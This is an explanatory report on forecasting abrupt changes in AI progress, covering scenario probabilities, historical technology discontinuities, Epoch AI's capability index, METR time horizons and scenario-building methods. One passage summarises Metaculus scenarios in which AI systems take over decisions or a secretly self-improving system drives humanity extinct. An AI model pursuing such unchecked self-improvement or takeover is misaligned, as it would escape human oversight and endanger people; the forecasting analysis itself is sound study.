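# Forecasting sudden shifts in AI progress with scenarios and probabilities

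## What is a scenario forecast with probabilities?

A scenario forecast with probabilities describes several distinct scenarios, gives each a probability, and forecasts particular outcomes within each. A scenario is a possible course of events, or a possible state of the world at a stated date. The method appeals to people who forecast artificial intelligence because progress in AI may depart from its past trend. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the American research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) observe that extending a trend line cannot predict a breakthrough or a plateau, because it assumes continuity. A set of scenarios can include both. Assigning the probabilities is hard because few past cases resemble the one in question.

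For example, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, surveyed economists, employees of AI companies, policy researchers, members of the public and superforecasters (people with a record of high accuracy in forecasting tournaments). The survey described three scenarios for 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant that can do half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person a day. In the moderate scenario, it can do almost all freelance software jobs that would take five days. In the rapid scenario, AI systems surpass people at most cognitive and physical tasks.

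### Four ways to state a forecast

The simplest forecast is a single value, called a point forecast, such as "artificial general intelligence will arrive in 2035". (Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, has many definitions; Sarma and colleagues mean AI that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level.) A point forecast is easy to check afterwards, but it doesn't show how unsure the forecaster was.

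A probability distribution shows uncertainty by spreading probability over the possible values. Sarma and colleagues report that in January 2023 Samotsvety, a team of accomplished forecasters, put about 28 percent on AGI or something similarly transformative by 2030, with a median date of around 2043. Both figures are points on one distribution over dates. Such a distribution leaves out the path to AGI. AGI could arrive in 2040 after seventeen years of steady improvement, or after fifteen years of little progress and an abrupt breakthrough, and the distribution gives a single probability for 2040 that covers both.

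Scenarios without probabilities describe how events could unfold but not how likely they are. Convergence Analysis, a research group, builds an example from two questions. The first is whether AGI will come in about five years, in about twenty, or not within the planning period ("business as usual"). The second is whether making AI safe will be easy, middling or very hard. Together the answers give nine scenarios, and a planner can test a policy against all of them without deciding which is most likely. The combinations matter because someone who generally wants AGI to come later might prefer it sooner if safety is easy.

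The fourth form puts a probability on each scenario. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the survey by Karger and colleagues, reports that the economists gave the moderate scenario a 47 percent chance and the rapid one 14 percent, which leaves about 39 percent for the slow one. Some planners think numbers like these do more harm than good.

Scenarios and expert probabilities have partly separate histories. In the 1950s Herman Kahn, a strategist at RAND, described imagined courses of a nuclear war in detail and called them scenarios, a term he borrowed from film-making. His colleagues Olaf Helmer and Norman Dalkey worked on the Delphi method, in which experts answer questions anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers and revise their own. In the early 1970s Pierre Wack and other planners at the oil company Royal Dutch Shell brought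 scenarios into business, generally without probabilities. They became famous for having considered a sharp rise in the oil price before it happened in 1973. AI forecasters drew on both traditions. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019) collected experts' forecasts for five scenarios in which AI changes society on a very large scale, and Sarma and colleagues cite a review of thirteen Delphi studies from 2014 to 2024 on the future of AI. The survey by Karger and colleagues goes further by asking respondents both how probable each scenario is and what the economy would look like in it.

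### Combining the parts

A forecast of an outcome on the assumption that a named scenario occurs is a conditional forecast. An unconditional forecast, which Karger and colleagues also call "all-things-considered", takes every scenario into account at once. A standard rule of probability connects the two. If Y is the outcome of interest, then

P(Y) = Σ P(scenario k) × P(Y given scenario k),

where the sign Σ means "add this up over all the scenarios". Suppose, to invent a case, that a ministry wants to know the chance that its country will lose more than a third of its call-centre jobs by 2032. Its forecasters settle on these numbers:

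| Scenario for 2030 | Scenario probability | Chance of the job loss in that scenario | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 50% | 4% | 2% |
| Moderate | 35% | 20% | 7% |
| Rapid | 15% | 60% | 9% |
| All | 100% | | 18% |

The unconditional forecast is 18 percent, and half of it comes from the rapid scenario, which the forecasters think is least likely, so that row of the table deserves the most scrutiny. If the ministry moves ten percentage points of probability from slow to moderate, the total rises only to 19.6 percent, while moving them from slow to rapid raises it to 23.6 percent. The table makes it easy to change an assumption and see how much the forecast changes, which is called sensitivity analysis.

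Splitting the forecast also shows where people disagree. Suppose two economists both see a 10 percent chance of an economic boom and think it impossible without rapid AI progress. One might put 10 percent on rapid progress and regard a boom as certain to follow, while the other might put 50 percent on rapid progress and give a boom a 20 percent chance of following. Although their unconditional forecasts match, they would react very differently to news that AI was advancing fast.

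The formula holds only if the scenarios exclude one another and together cover every case. If two of them overlap, the sum double-counts the cases they share. The sum is also incomplete if the scenarios leave some cases out. If the ministry had put 40 percent on the slow scenario and left 10 percent for courses that nobody had described, the three rows would add up to 17.6 percent, but the true total could be anywhere from 17.6 to 27.6 percent.

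Detailed scenarios never cover every possible future if read literally. The world in 2030 will not match any of the survey's three descriptions point by point, and Karger and colleagues warned their respondents that progress might be slow in some abilities and rapid in others. The Forecasting Research Institute avoids this problem by reporting the probability that a scenario "would most closely match the world in 2030". Ties aside, every possible world is closest to exactly one scenario, so the probabilities can add up to 100 percent. But "rapid" then includes many worlds milder than its description. A forecaster who estimates job losses as if the full description came true, and then multiplies them by the probability that "rapid" is the closest match, will get too high a total.

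The same sum works for averages, such as expected growth, but not for medians. A small chance of an extreme outcome can shift an average a lot but barely move the median, so a headline forecast can look unremarkable even when there is a real chance of upheaval. In the survey, economists' unconditional forecasts stayed close to historical trends. Assuming rapid progress, they forecast GDP growth of 3.5 percent, and the range of outcomes they thought plausible widened.

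### Three curves that can all feel sudden

People use "sudden" for at least three different patterns. Suppose a score starts at 100 and rises by 10 points a year, reaching 150 after five years.

On the first curve, a new system appears in year five and scores 200, and progress then continues at 10 points a year. The jump is a discontinuity, a single advance that puts a measure far above its past trend. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* measures a jump by how many years the same gain would have taken at the earlier pace, which here is five. One of its examples is a 2007 jump in the computer chess rating record, worth a little over five years of progress. The size depends on how one extends the old trend, which AI Impacts acknowledges is a matter of judgement. It also excludes measures that start from zero, because the first scooter would otherwise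 count as infinitely many years of scooter progress.

On the second curve, the score rises by 10 points a year until year five and by 20 points a year after that. This is a trend break, a lasting change in the rate of progress. One year after the break, the score is only 10 points above the old line, a gap that ordinary noise could hide. By year ten it has reached 250, the same as the first curve. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, modelled an acceleration with a single breakpoint but cautioned that real accelerations might be more continuous. The extreme case of gradual acceleration is a feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research, so that each step comes a little faster than the last. AI Impacts does not strictly count this as a discontinuity, but says it could look much like one to people living through it.

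The third curve rises by 10 points every year. Suppose a call centre can use the system only once it scores 175. The firm has no use for it in year seven, when it scores 170, but buys it in year eight, when it scores 180. Jobs with many steps produce the same effect. If a job has ten steps and all of them must go right, a system that gets each step right 80 percent of the time finishes about 11 percent of jobs. At 95 percent per step, it finishes about 60 percent. Sarma and colleagues describe research on language models in which abilities that had seemed to appear abruptly showed smooth improvement once the researchers replaced pass-or-fail scoring with a finer measure.

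A regime is a period in which progress follows one stable pattern, such as a constant growth rate. The second curve contains two regimes. The third contains one, and so does the first if one treats the jump as an interruption. In all three cases, a forecaster who has seen only the years before the change has data from a single regime.

### Capability, deployment and society

A sudden shift can occur in AI technology, its use or its effects. Sarma and colleagues separate these into three stages. (Language models drafted most of the prose of their review, and the RAND team directed and checked it.) First, an AI system gains a capability, probably inside the company that built it, and outsiders may struggle to confirm it. Second, the capability is deployed, becoming part of widely used products and ways of working. Third, society changes, with measurable shifts in productivity, labour markets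 or national security. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 can both be right, because they are predicting different stages.

The gap between the stages can be long. When American factories adopted electricity, productivity gains across the sector came two to four decades after the first installations. At least between the first two stages, the gap can also be very short. ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its launch. Sarma and colleagues report the objection that sign-ups are the wrong comparison, because the economic effect depends on how deeply firms build a technology into their work.

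A shift can be abrupt at one stage and gradual at the next. If AI systems took over much of AI research, capabilities might advance sharply within months inside a few laboratories while the wider economy barely changed, and outsiders would see little of it. Conversely, modest improvements could transform an economy if everyone adopted them at once.

So a scenario has to specify which stage it describes, such as capability or adoption. Karger and colleagues told respondents that their scenarios described capabilities, and that regulation, social norms or difficult integration might delay adoption. They also counted a capability as achieved only if an AI system could do the task as cheaply and reliably as a person. This test is stricter than a laboratory demonstration, and meeting it would already remove two of the usual obstacles to deployment, high cost and unreliability.

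### Two measures of capability

Two measures recur in forecasts of AI, and both belong to the first stage. One is the time horizon, which METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025). METR pays skilled professionals to do a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then has an AI system attempt each task several times and fits a curve that relates the system's chance of success to the human time. The 50 percent time horizon is the task length at which that chance is one half, so a system with a two-hour horizon should succeed about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours.

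METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a time horizon refers to how long tasks take a person, not the AI, which is typically several times faster on tasks it completes. The AI's chance of success also varies among tasks of similar length. GPT-5, an OpenAI model with a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded on roughly a third of the tasks around that length, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The person in the comparison is a competent newcomer without a regular employee's background knowledge, and the tasks are tidier than most paid work. Horizons also depend on the type of task. METR (2026) found them 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require an AI to operate a computer by looking at the screen.

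Equal proportional increases in an AI system's time horizon may not reflect equal gains in ability. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take humans 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take them 2 minutes. Increasing a system's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. A system that moves through the easier range will appear to jump on a chart of time horizons without a matching jump in ability.

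The other yardstick, the Epoch Capabilities Index or ECI, is Epoch AI's answer to a practical nuisance. Standard tests of AI, known as benchmarks, tend to saturate within one to three years, meaning that the best systems score near the top and the test no longer separates them. Epoch AI's *Overview* explains that the index combines 41 benchmarks into one scale, using systems that have taken several of them to work out which are harder. The statistics come from educational testing, where examiners have to compare students who sat different papers. In Epoch AI's *Methodology* the expected score of a system on a benchmark is

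1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))),

where C is the system's capability (its ECI), D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope, which sets how fast scores climb as capability passes difficulty. When C equals D the expected score is 50 percent. Epoch AI fixes the scale by putting Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from the company Anthropic, at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Only differences on this scale carry meaning; it would make no sense to call GPT-5 fifteen percent more capable. Release dates play no part in the calculation, so if the index speeds up over time, Epoch AI did not build that in.

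The slopes show how the third curve arises in practice. On ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles with a steep slope, a system needs about 13 more ECI points to raise its expected score from 20 percent to 80 percent. On WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems with a shallow slope, it needs about 35. If the index rises by a steady 13 points a year, the puzzles go from mostly unsolved to mostly solved in one year, while the machine-learning problems take more than two and a half. Someone who followed only the puzzles would report a sudden advance even though the index rose at its usual pace.

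## How often does progress jump, and has AI progress jumped?

To estimate the probability of a sudden advance in AI, a forecaster can start with how often other technologies have advanced suddenly. The research group AI Impacts spent years collecting cases. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) covers 38 trends, including the height of the tallest building, the power of explosives and the speed of a message across the Atlantic.

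The trends are far from a random sample. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* describes how the researchers gathered about ninety suggestions of technologies whose progress might have jumped. They asked on Facebook and Quora, offered a bounty and searched Google Images for abrupt graphs. They then chose what to measure largely based on what historical data they could find. Eli Whitney's cotton gin, which removes seeds from cotton, might have changed how much cotton a worker cleaned in a day, what the cleaning cost or how many workers got hurt.

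They sized each jump in years of earlier progress:

jump = (new value − last value) ÷ earlier yearly rate − years since the last value.

Suppose a measure stood at 600 five years ago, had been rising by 2 a year, and now reaches 800. The gain of 200 would have taken 100 years at the old pace, but it took five, so the jump is 95 years. Because the elapsed time is subtracted, a trend that stalls for a century and then makes up all the lost ground at once has a jump of zero.

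The researchers called a jump of at least ten years substantial and one of at least a hundred years large. Many jumps occurred in trends too noisy or sparse to extrapolate with much confidence, so a researcher also judged whether each jump clearly broke with an established trend. Those that did are "robust". The search found 88 substantial jumps, of which 39 were large and 14 were both large and robust. Ten events produced these 14 jumps, which occurred in 12 of the 38 trends (32 percent).

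### What the jumps looked like

*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes the ten events. The largest modern jump came with nuclear weapons. Over about a thousand years, explosives had gone from half as effective as TNT by weight to twice as effective. The first nuclear weapons were around 4,500 times as effective as TNT, a jump equal to about seven thousand years of progress at the earlier rate.

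The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919, was about four times as fast as the quickest ocean liner. The Wright brothers' machine of 1903 could already fly at roughly the speed that liners would reach in 1909. Aeroplanes kept getting faster over the next sixteen years, but they could not fly far enough to affect the record for crossing the Atlantic. When their range finally reached about 1,600 miles, the record rose by all of that improvement at once. The intercontinental missile caused a similar jump in 1957. The existing record gave no warning of this second jump, but Grace points out that someone watching rocket speeds could have forecast it, because rockets were improving faster than aeroplanes and a rocket that can cross an ocean has to be very fast.

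The size of a jump can depend a lot on which curve the researcher extends. The *Great Eastern*, a steamship of 1858, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. It was around 400 years ahead of the trend if past growth is extended as a straight line or an exponential. But the size of British warships had been following a hyperbola, a curve that heads for infinity at a finite date, and the ship was only 11 to 13 years ahead of that curve. Ship sizes did not keep following the hyperbola, and Grace's impression is that shipbuilders took another forty years to exceed the *Great Eastern*.

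Some famous inventions produced no clear jump in measures that AI Impacts checked. Penicillin caused no discontinuity in American syphilis deaths, which were already falling. AlexNet, the neural network that transformed image recognition in 2012, was only a few years ahead of a short trend. Nuclear weapons were far more powerful for their weight than earlier explosives, but they were not clearly cheaper for the same explosive power.

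Changes in the rate of progress were common. Grace found a relatively sharp change in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those 15 at least one such change coincided with a jump. In 1987 a new ceramic raised the record temperature for superconductivity, the loss of all electrical resistance, by 140 years' worth of progress. The record had been rising by 0.41 degrees a year, and afterwards it rose by 5.7 degrees a year. Grace suggests that a jump should therefore make people expect more fast progress, though she calls this a quick observation that needs checking. In the earliest case on her list, the fast progress eventually stopped. The Egyptians built four taller pyramids in about a century after the Pyramid of Djoser, and then nobody built anything taller for nearly four thousand years.

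### What the record implies for AI

Because the researchers went looking for jumps, 32 percent is at best a loose upper limit for technology in general. Jumps were also more common in product features, such as the size of ships or the firing rate of guns, which averaged 4.6 substantial jumps per trend, against 0.7 for all other trends. A score on one AI benchmark probably resembles a product feature more than a broad index does, so jumps should be less surprising on single benchmarks than on broad indexes.

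On average, each trend had about one large, robust jump per thousand years. For a single measure chosen in advance, that is roughly a 1 percent chance per decade. Someone who watches a hundred unrelated measures has almost a 10 percent chance each year of seeing at least one jump. A scenario that includes "a jump in AI" therefore has to specify the measure beforehand, because otherwise a jump in any measure would count.

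AI Impacts also counted only jumps of at least ten years' progress, but a two-year jump would upset most companies' and governments' plans for AI. Epoch AI's capabilities index, the ECI, has recently risen by about 15 points a year, so a ten-year jump would be about 150 points. The entire rise from GPT-3.5 in March 2022 to the leading model of November 2025 was about 35 points. AI Impacts' figures are good reason to doubt that AI will jump a century ahead in one step, but they are much weaker evidence against shocks of the size that planners worry about. The 15 trends that changed pace also suggest that a set of scenarios should give substantial weight to a new rate of progress.

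### Arguments for a jump near human-level AI

AI Impacts reviewed the arguments that AI differs from other technologies and found none convincing, though it considers the question open.

One argument for expecting a jump in AI progress is that intelligence may depend on a single key insight. Evolution produced human intelligence fairly quickly, which suggests that the underlying principle could be simple and might be discovered in one step. AI Impacts replies that people have discovered many simple and valuable things, yet jumps have remained rare. This reply depends on the base rate, which AI Impacts called extremely low when it had verified only about five jumps of more than ten years' progress. After the longer search, Grace wrote that jumps were more common than she had thought, "though still not that common". Two of her ten events, nuclear weapons and the new superconductors, closely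 followed discoveries in basic physics. She doesn't claim a pattern, since the twentieth century had dozens of comparable discoveries and most produced no jump that she knows of.

A second argument is that steady improvement can produce a jump in usefulness when it crosses a threshold, as when a boat becomes good enough to reach the next island. AI Impacts responds with the example of a gun that is worth a hundred times more once its bullets travel at 500 metres a second. Manufacturers would pay up to nearly a hundred times more to make one, so they would start trying long before it became cheap. Bullet speed might jump when the gun arrived, but value for money would not. Nuclear weapons fit this account. The response works only if developers can see the threshold coming. Even then, capability could still jump, which matters to anyone concerned with what a weapon can do and not with its price.

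In the AI version of this argument, the threshold is human performance. A system slightly worse than a human worker might be worth little, and one slightly better might be worth a great deal. But AI Impacts expects machines to overtake people gradually, one task at a time, because workers differ widely in skill and machines compare better with them on some tasks than on others.

Unused hardware could amplify a jump in AI progress, but something else would have to cause the jump. Training an AI system takes far more computing power than running it, so a company that has just trained the first human-level system could immediately run a huge number of copies. AI Impacts compares this with a new audio player, which can also spread to millions of machines at once, but with little effect because those machines already had a slightly worse one. Gains from using more hardware would also need some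 other jump to amplify, because developers would already have taken any that were large and cheap.

Human evolution is the oldest precedent. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* quotes the argument that humans are far more capable than chimpanzees despite sharing most of their DNA, which weakly suggests that general intelligence has a built-in threshold, like a machine that becomes much more powerful once the last gear is added. AI Impacts objects that evolution was never selecting for physics or engineering, so chimpanzees are no evidence of what a process aimed at those skills would have produced along the way. Much of the human advantage may also come from language and shared knowledge, which belong to groups.

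### Christiano's case for continuous progress

Several of these replies assume that the system just before the breakthrough will be nearly as good. In *Takeoff speeds*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano (2018) builds a general argument on that assumption. He reasons that it is easier to work out how to make a slightly worse version of something than to make the thing itself, so somebody will build a slightly worse AGI first. He expects that system to transform the economy and military power, so the world will already have been changing rapidly for a while when the better one arrives.

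Christiano expressed this as a testable forecast that world output will double within some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Kokotajlo, writing for AI Impacts, searched the history of world output for exceptions to this kind of pattern, where output doubled quickly without first doubling more slowly. The centuries after 1300 were close to being an exception, but an earlier doubling ruled them out.

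In 2021 Christiano debated the question with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned of a sudden transition. *MIRI conversations technology forecasting and gradualism* describes Christiano as expecting investment and capabilities to ramp up continuously (a soft takeoff) and Yudkowsky as expecting a hard takeoff. They disagreed most about whether there will be AI systems that fall just short of a breakthrough but are still useful. An aeroplane that could fly only 1,500 of the 1,600 miles across the Atlantic carried nobody across, whereas audio players were useful at every stage of their development. Language models have so far come in many partly useful versions, which favours Christiano's view, but the record does not yet include the systems the two men were arguing about.

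Christiano's forecast also concerns the economy, which can lag behind the technology. His test might show no sudden takeoff for some time after a sudden advance inside one laboratory, so it would be the wrong measure for a government worried about what that laboratory's systems could do.

### The break of 2024

AI now has enough of a record to examine directly. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* tests whether the ECI changed pace, using the 17 models that each held the highest score at some point between December 2021 and December 2025. Epoch AI fitted two straight lines that meet at a breakpoint. In symbols,

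ECI(t) = a + b·t + c·max(0, t − τ),

where t is time, τ is the date of the break, b is the yearly rise before it and b + c the yearly rise after it. Epoch AI tried 5,000 possible dates and kept the one that left the smallest squared errors. That was 8 April 2024. The index rose by 8.3 points a year before the break and 15.5 after it.

A line with a break in it always fits at least as well as a straight one, so Epoch AI also compared the two using AIC and BIC, standard scores that penalise extra parameters. The broken line scored better on both. When Epoch AI resampled the data 2,000 times, the broken line scored better 90 percent of the time on AIC and about 80 percent on BIC. The resampling also gave wide 90 percent intervals for the size of the speed-up (1.3 to 3.1 times the earlier pace) and the date of the break (March 2023 to August 2024).

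Epoch AI links the acceleration to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering and owe much of their skill to reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error. The dates fit only loosely, because the first reasoning model, OpenAI's o1-preview, came out in September 2024, after the whole of that interval. *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* raises the same difficulty for time horizons, where a two-line fit puts the start of the faster trend in February or March 2024 and several models without this kind of reasoning lie on it. But Epoch AI's method may date the acceleration too early, because it requires the two lines to meet and so cannot represent a jump. If scores jumped in late 2024, the best-fitting continuous line would have to steepen earlier to reach them.

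Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) removed that restriction. It compared eight kinds of curve on four measures by fitting each curve to earlier models and scoring its predictions of later ones. On three measures (the ECI, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics tests), separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models did best. Reasoning models showed a one-off jump and improved two to three times as fast as the others. On the fourth measure, which Epoch AI built from the WeirdML machine-learning problems, a single straight line did best.

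WeirdML may be the exception because it gives a model only five attempts and no outside tools, a setting that recent training has not focused on, or because its data include only about a year of models from before the change. The three measures that sped up consist mostly of programming and mathematics, which suit reinforcement learning because a computer can check the answers. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* argues that the ECI and the time horizon may have accelerated together because of a shared flaw in measurement, in which case their agreement is weak confirmation. On balance, 2024 looks like a trend break in programming and mathematics, possibly with a small jump as well. It is unknown whether AI sped up as much at work that is harder to check.

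### How large was the jump to o1-preview?

The estimated size of the small jump depends heavily on the choices behind the calculation. In Epoch AI's table, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130.0 in June 2024 and o1-preview scores 135.2 84 days later, a rise of 5.2 points. At the earlier rate of 8.3 points a year, the score would have risen 1.9 points in that time. The extra 3.3 points equal about 0.4 years of progress at that rate.

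Gemini 1.5 Pro, which Google released a month before Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scores 132.3 in the same table. If that score is taken as the previous record, nearly all of the surplus disappears. The surplus also shrinks if the faster trend had already begun by the summer of 2024, because the trend would then account for more of the rise. It grows again if the comparison is extended to the full version of o1, which OpenAI released in December 2024 and which scored 142.3.

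| From | To | Assumed earlier rate (points a year) | Rise | Expected rise | Size of jump |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | o1-preview | 8.3 | 5.2 | 1.9 | 146 days |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | o1-preview | 15.5 | 5.2 | 3.6 | 40 days |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | o1-preview | 8.3 | 2.9 | 2.5 | 17 days |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | o1 | 8.3 | 10.0 | 4.7 | 229 days |

Epoch AI's interval for o1-preview runs from 129.7 to 139.7, wide enough to cover the surplus in any of the first three rows. On METR's measure, o1-preview even falls short of the trend. The 50 percent time horizon rose from 18.7 minutes for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 22.2 for o1-preview, but a doubling time of seven months would have taken it to about 24.6. It is doubtful that o1-preview was a jump. It mattered more as an early sign of a faster trend, which nobody could have established from one release.

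### Time horizons over different windows

Kwa and colleagues first estimated that time horizons doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2024. In January 2026, METR revised the estimate to 196 days over the whole series, 131 days counting from 2023 and 89 days counting from 2024.

Part of the difference comes from where each window starts, because growth measured from early 2024 includes the recovery from a slow period. Among the METR values that Epoch AI tabulates, a version of GPT-4 from November 2023 has a horizon of 8.6 minutes, while Claude 3 Opus and a newer GPT-4, both from early 2024, have horizons of only 6.4 and 6.6 minutes. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then reached 18.7 minutes in June. That is nearly triple the horizon of the GPT-4 version released ten weeks earlier, in April, but the increase over the November record is almost exactly what a seven-month doubling time predicts.

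The slow patch cannot explain all of the speedup. The horizon doubled about every 132 days between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, which reached 289 minutes in November 2025, and that growth involved no catching up. METR's interval for Opus 4.5 runs from 109 to 1,225 minutes, which implies a doubling time of about 205 days at the low end and 86 at the high end. A doubling time of 205 days is hardly faster than the original estimate. Time horizons therefore support a trend break in 2024 but leave its size very uncertain. A forecaster who uses the 89-day figure instead of the 196-day one is assuming that the faster pace will last, and should say so.

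### Tests that create and conceal jumps

The best-known argument over whether AI progress jumps began with a comparison of small and large language models. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Jason Wei and colleagues, 2022) collected tasks on which small models did no better than chance and much larger ones did well. It called these abilities emergent because nobody could have predicted them by extrapolating from the smaller models' results.

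The following year, Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the scoring caused the apparent jumps. If a model has to add two long numbers and gets one digit wrong, an exact-match test gives it no credit. When the researchers gave partial credit for nearly correct answers, the same models' scores rose smoothly with size. More than 92 percent of the emergent abilities they examined on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under two all-or-nothing metrics. However, later work found some tasks on which, even with finer scoring, performance stayed at chance until a model had learned enough from its training data, and then rose.

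Most of these sudden rises did not reflect equally sudden gains in the models' underlying skill, though they can still be real for a user who needs a correct sum. The finer score is more useful to forecasters because it can reveal improvement while the pass rate is still zero.

How often companies release models also affects how sudden or fast progress appears. If a laboratory improves steadily but releases a model once a year, outsiders see yearly jumps. If it begins to release one every month, they see more records and may mistake this for faster progress. To guard against this effect, Epoch AI repeated its 2026 analysis with daily values interpolated between releases, and its main conclusions held.

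A test can also hide a jump if it has too few difficult tasks. METR's chart had reached roughly 17 hours by April 2026, according to an explainer by Globaia, and METR considers measurements above 16 hours less reliable. Suppose one system has a horizon of 20 hours and its successor has a horizon of 100. Both might complete almost every task in the test, so the fivefold gain would barely show. If METR later added longer tasks, the gain would appear on the chart all at once, perhaps long after it had happened.

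### A second acceleration at Anthropic

METR published newer evidence on 5 November 2026, after eleven weeks inside Anthropic with access to data on unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that scores on Anthropic's own version of the ECI had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR thinks Anthropic's use of AI in its own research accounts for most of the increase.

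Whether this is a jump or a trend break depends on which models one counts. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement), notes that public models alone could show a single step at Claude Mythos, a powerful model that Anthropic introduced in 2026, and an otherwise unchanged pace. Including unreleased models turns the step into a steeper slope. Anthropic's earlier estimate of the change in slope, which left out the newest of these models, was about 1.7. This matters for forecasting because after a step, next year's progress should resemble last year's, while on a steeper slope the gap from the old trend keeps growing.

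The slope is the better reading of METR's figures, but it is provisional. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's warnings that the index measures tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the improvement, and that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make an ordinary pace look fast. Allowing for these doubts, METR estimated a speed-up of 1.3 to 3 times in well-defined tasks. That estimate covers a single company, so multiplying it by the near-doubling in 2024 that Epoch AI reported, which describes the best model from any company, would be a mistake.

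Outsiders can do little to settle the matter because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful to its conclusions. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), accepted that the removal makes METR's work harder to check. He defended it, saying that publishing the causes of the speed-up could help other developers go faster too.

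## How are AI scenarios built, and should they carry probabilities?

Forecasters have good reason, based on the history of technology, to include a change of pace among the possible futures of AI, but that history does not settle which other futures to describe. Scenario builders have a few standard methods for choosing them. The choice matters because forecasters cannot give a probability to a shift that nobody has described.

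### Two axes of uncertainty

In the simplest method, planners list the forces that could shape the outcome and keep the two that seem both most important and most uncertain. They choose two opposite extremes for each force and write a story for each of the four combinations. The World Economic Forum's *Four Futures for Jobs in the New Economy* (2026), for example, explores how advances in AI and trends in talent could affect work by 2030. If a planner reduces these to fast or slow progress and a well or badly prepared workforce, one of the four stories has to explain what happens when AI advances quickly and workers aren't ready.

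Four quadrants are easy to remember, but all the uncertainties have to fit into two axes. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, faced this problem in 2023 when it built four scenarios for 2030 with the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced technology. One axis combined the speed of AI's takeoff with whether one developer or several would lead. The other combined cooperation between laboratories with cooperation between countries. Four separate yes-or-no questions would have given sixteen combinations.

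In "The Pause Perdures", society has halted AI at roughly the level of GPT-5. In "Gatekeeper", a multinational non-governmental organisation controls a single system far more capable than any other. In "Accelerando, Diminuendo", competing companies' systems take over more and more decisions, and by 2030 the human population is falling sharply. In "Crash on Takeoff", a company secretly helps its system improve itself, and humanity is extinct by 2030.

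These four end states are mutually exclusive, but they leave a large gap because none of them covers a 2030 in which AI has kept improving, several companies sell it and no catastrophe has happened.

Metaculus and the institute gave no probabilities to the scenarios, but they asked roughly twenty forecasters and specialists for probabilities of particular policies and events. Each question got five or six answers on average. The median forecast was a 2 percent chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2030. "Crash on Takeoff" ends in extinction, which would count as such a catastrophe, so the same people, if consistent, could not have given that scenario a median probability above 2 percent. Making it one of the four scenarios is reasonable in an exercise meant to find policies that reduce extreme risks, but anyone who took the four as a fair sample of the future would greatly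 overestimate the chance of extinction.

### Morphological analysis

Morphological analysis, which the astronomer Fritz Zwicky developed in the 1940s, can handle more than two uncertainties. The analyst lists the parameters that matter, gives each a few possible values, forms every combination and removes the inconsistent ones. *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), from the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, used this method to build five scenarios with ten endings in total.

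The Centre for Future Generations began with 25 parameters that could change important decisions. It cut them to nine by dropping those it judged to be mainly causes or effects of the others, then turned each into a yes-or-no question. For "Automated AI R&D", for instance, the answer is yes if AI agents could make the whole AI research process at least three times as fast, even if nobody uses them that way. Nine questions have 2⁹ = 512 possible sets of answers.

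Few teams could think carefully about 512 worlds, so the researchers checked small groups of answers. Nine questions form 36 pairs, and each pair has four possible combinations of answers, so there are only 144 combinations to check. Ruling out one combination removes a quarter of the worlds. The researchers rejected an arms race between the United States and China without automated AI research, and that rule alone would leave 384 worlds. They also rejected any world that combined a developer with a clear lead over everyone, a narrow American lead over China and no international agreement. Together the two rules would leave 336.

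The researchers grouped the surviving combinations into about ten narratives, wrote them out year by year and revised them with the help of twenty outside experts. In the drafts, they had assumed that an AI arms race would lead to acute conflict. After some feedback that the rivals might instead settle into a long stand-off, they wrote an ending for each outcome.

The removals need close scrutiny because some of them rest on judgements of probability. An arms race without automated research is logically possible, since two governments could each spend ten billion dollars on AI that only doubles the speed of research. The Centre rejected this combination because it thought governments would be unlikely to escalate without larger gains. It also left out a combination in which developers release powerful models for anyone to download and no large-scale misuse follows. It did not consider this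 unlikely, but thought misuse mattered more to policymakers. The five scenarios therefore don't cover every case, so their probabilities would not add up to 100 percent.

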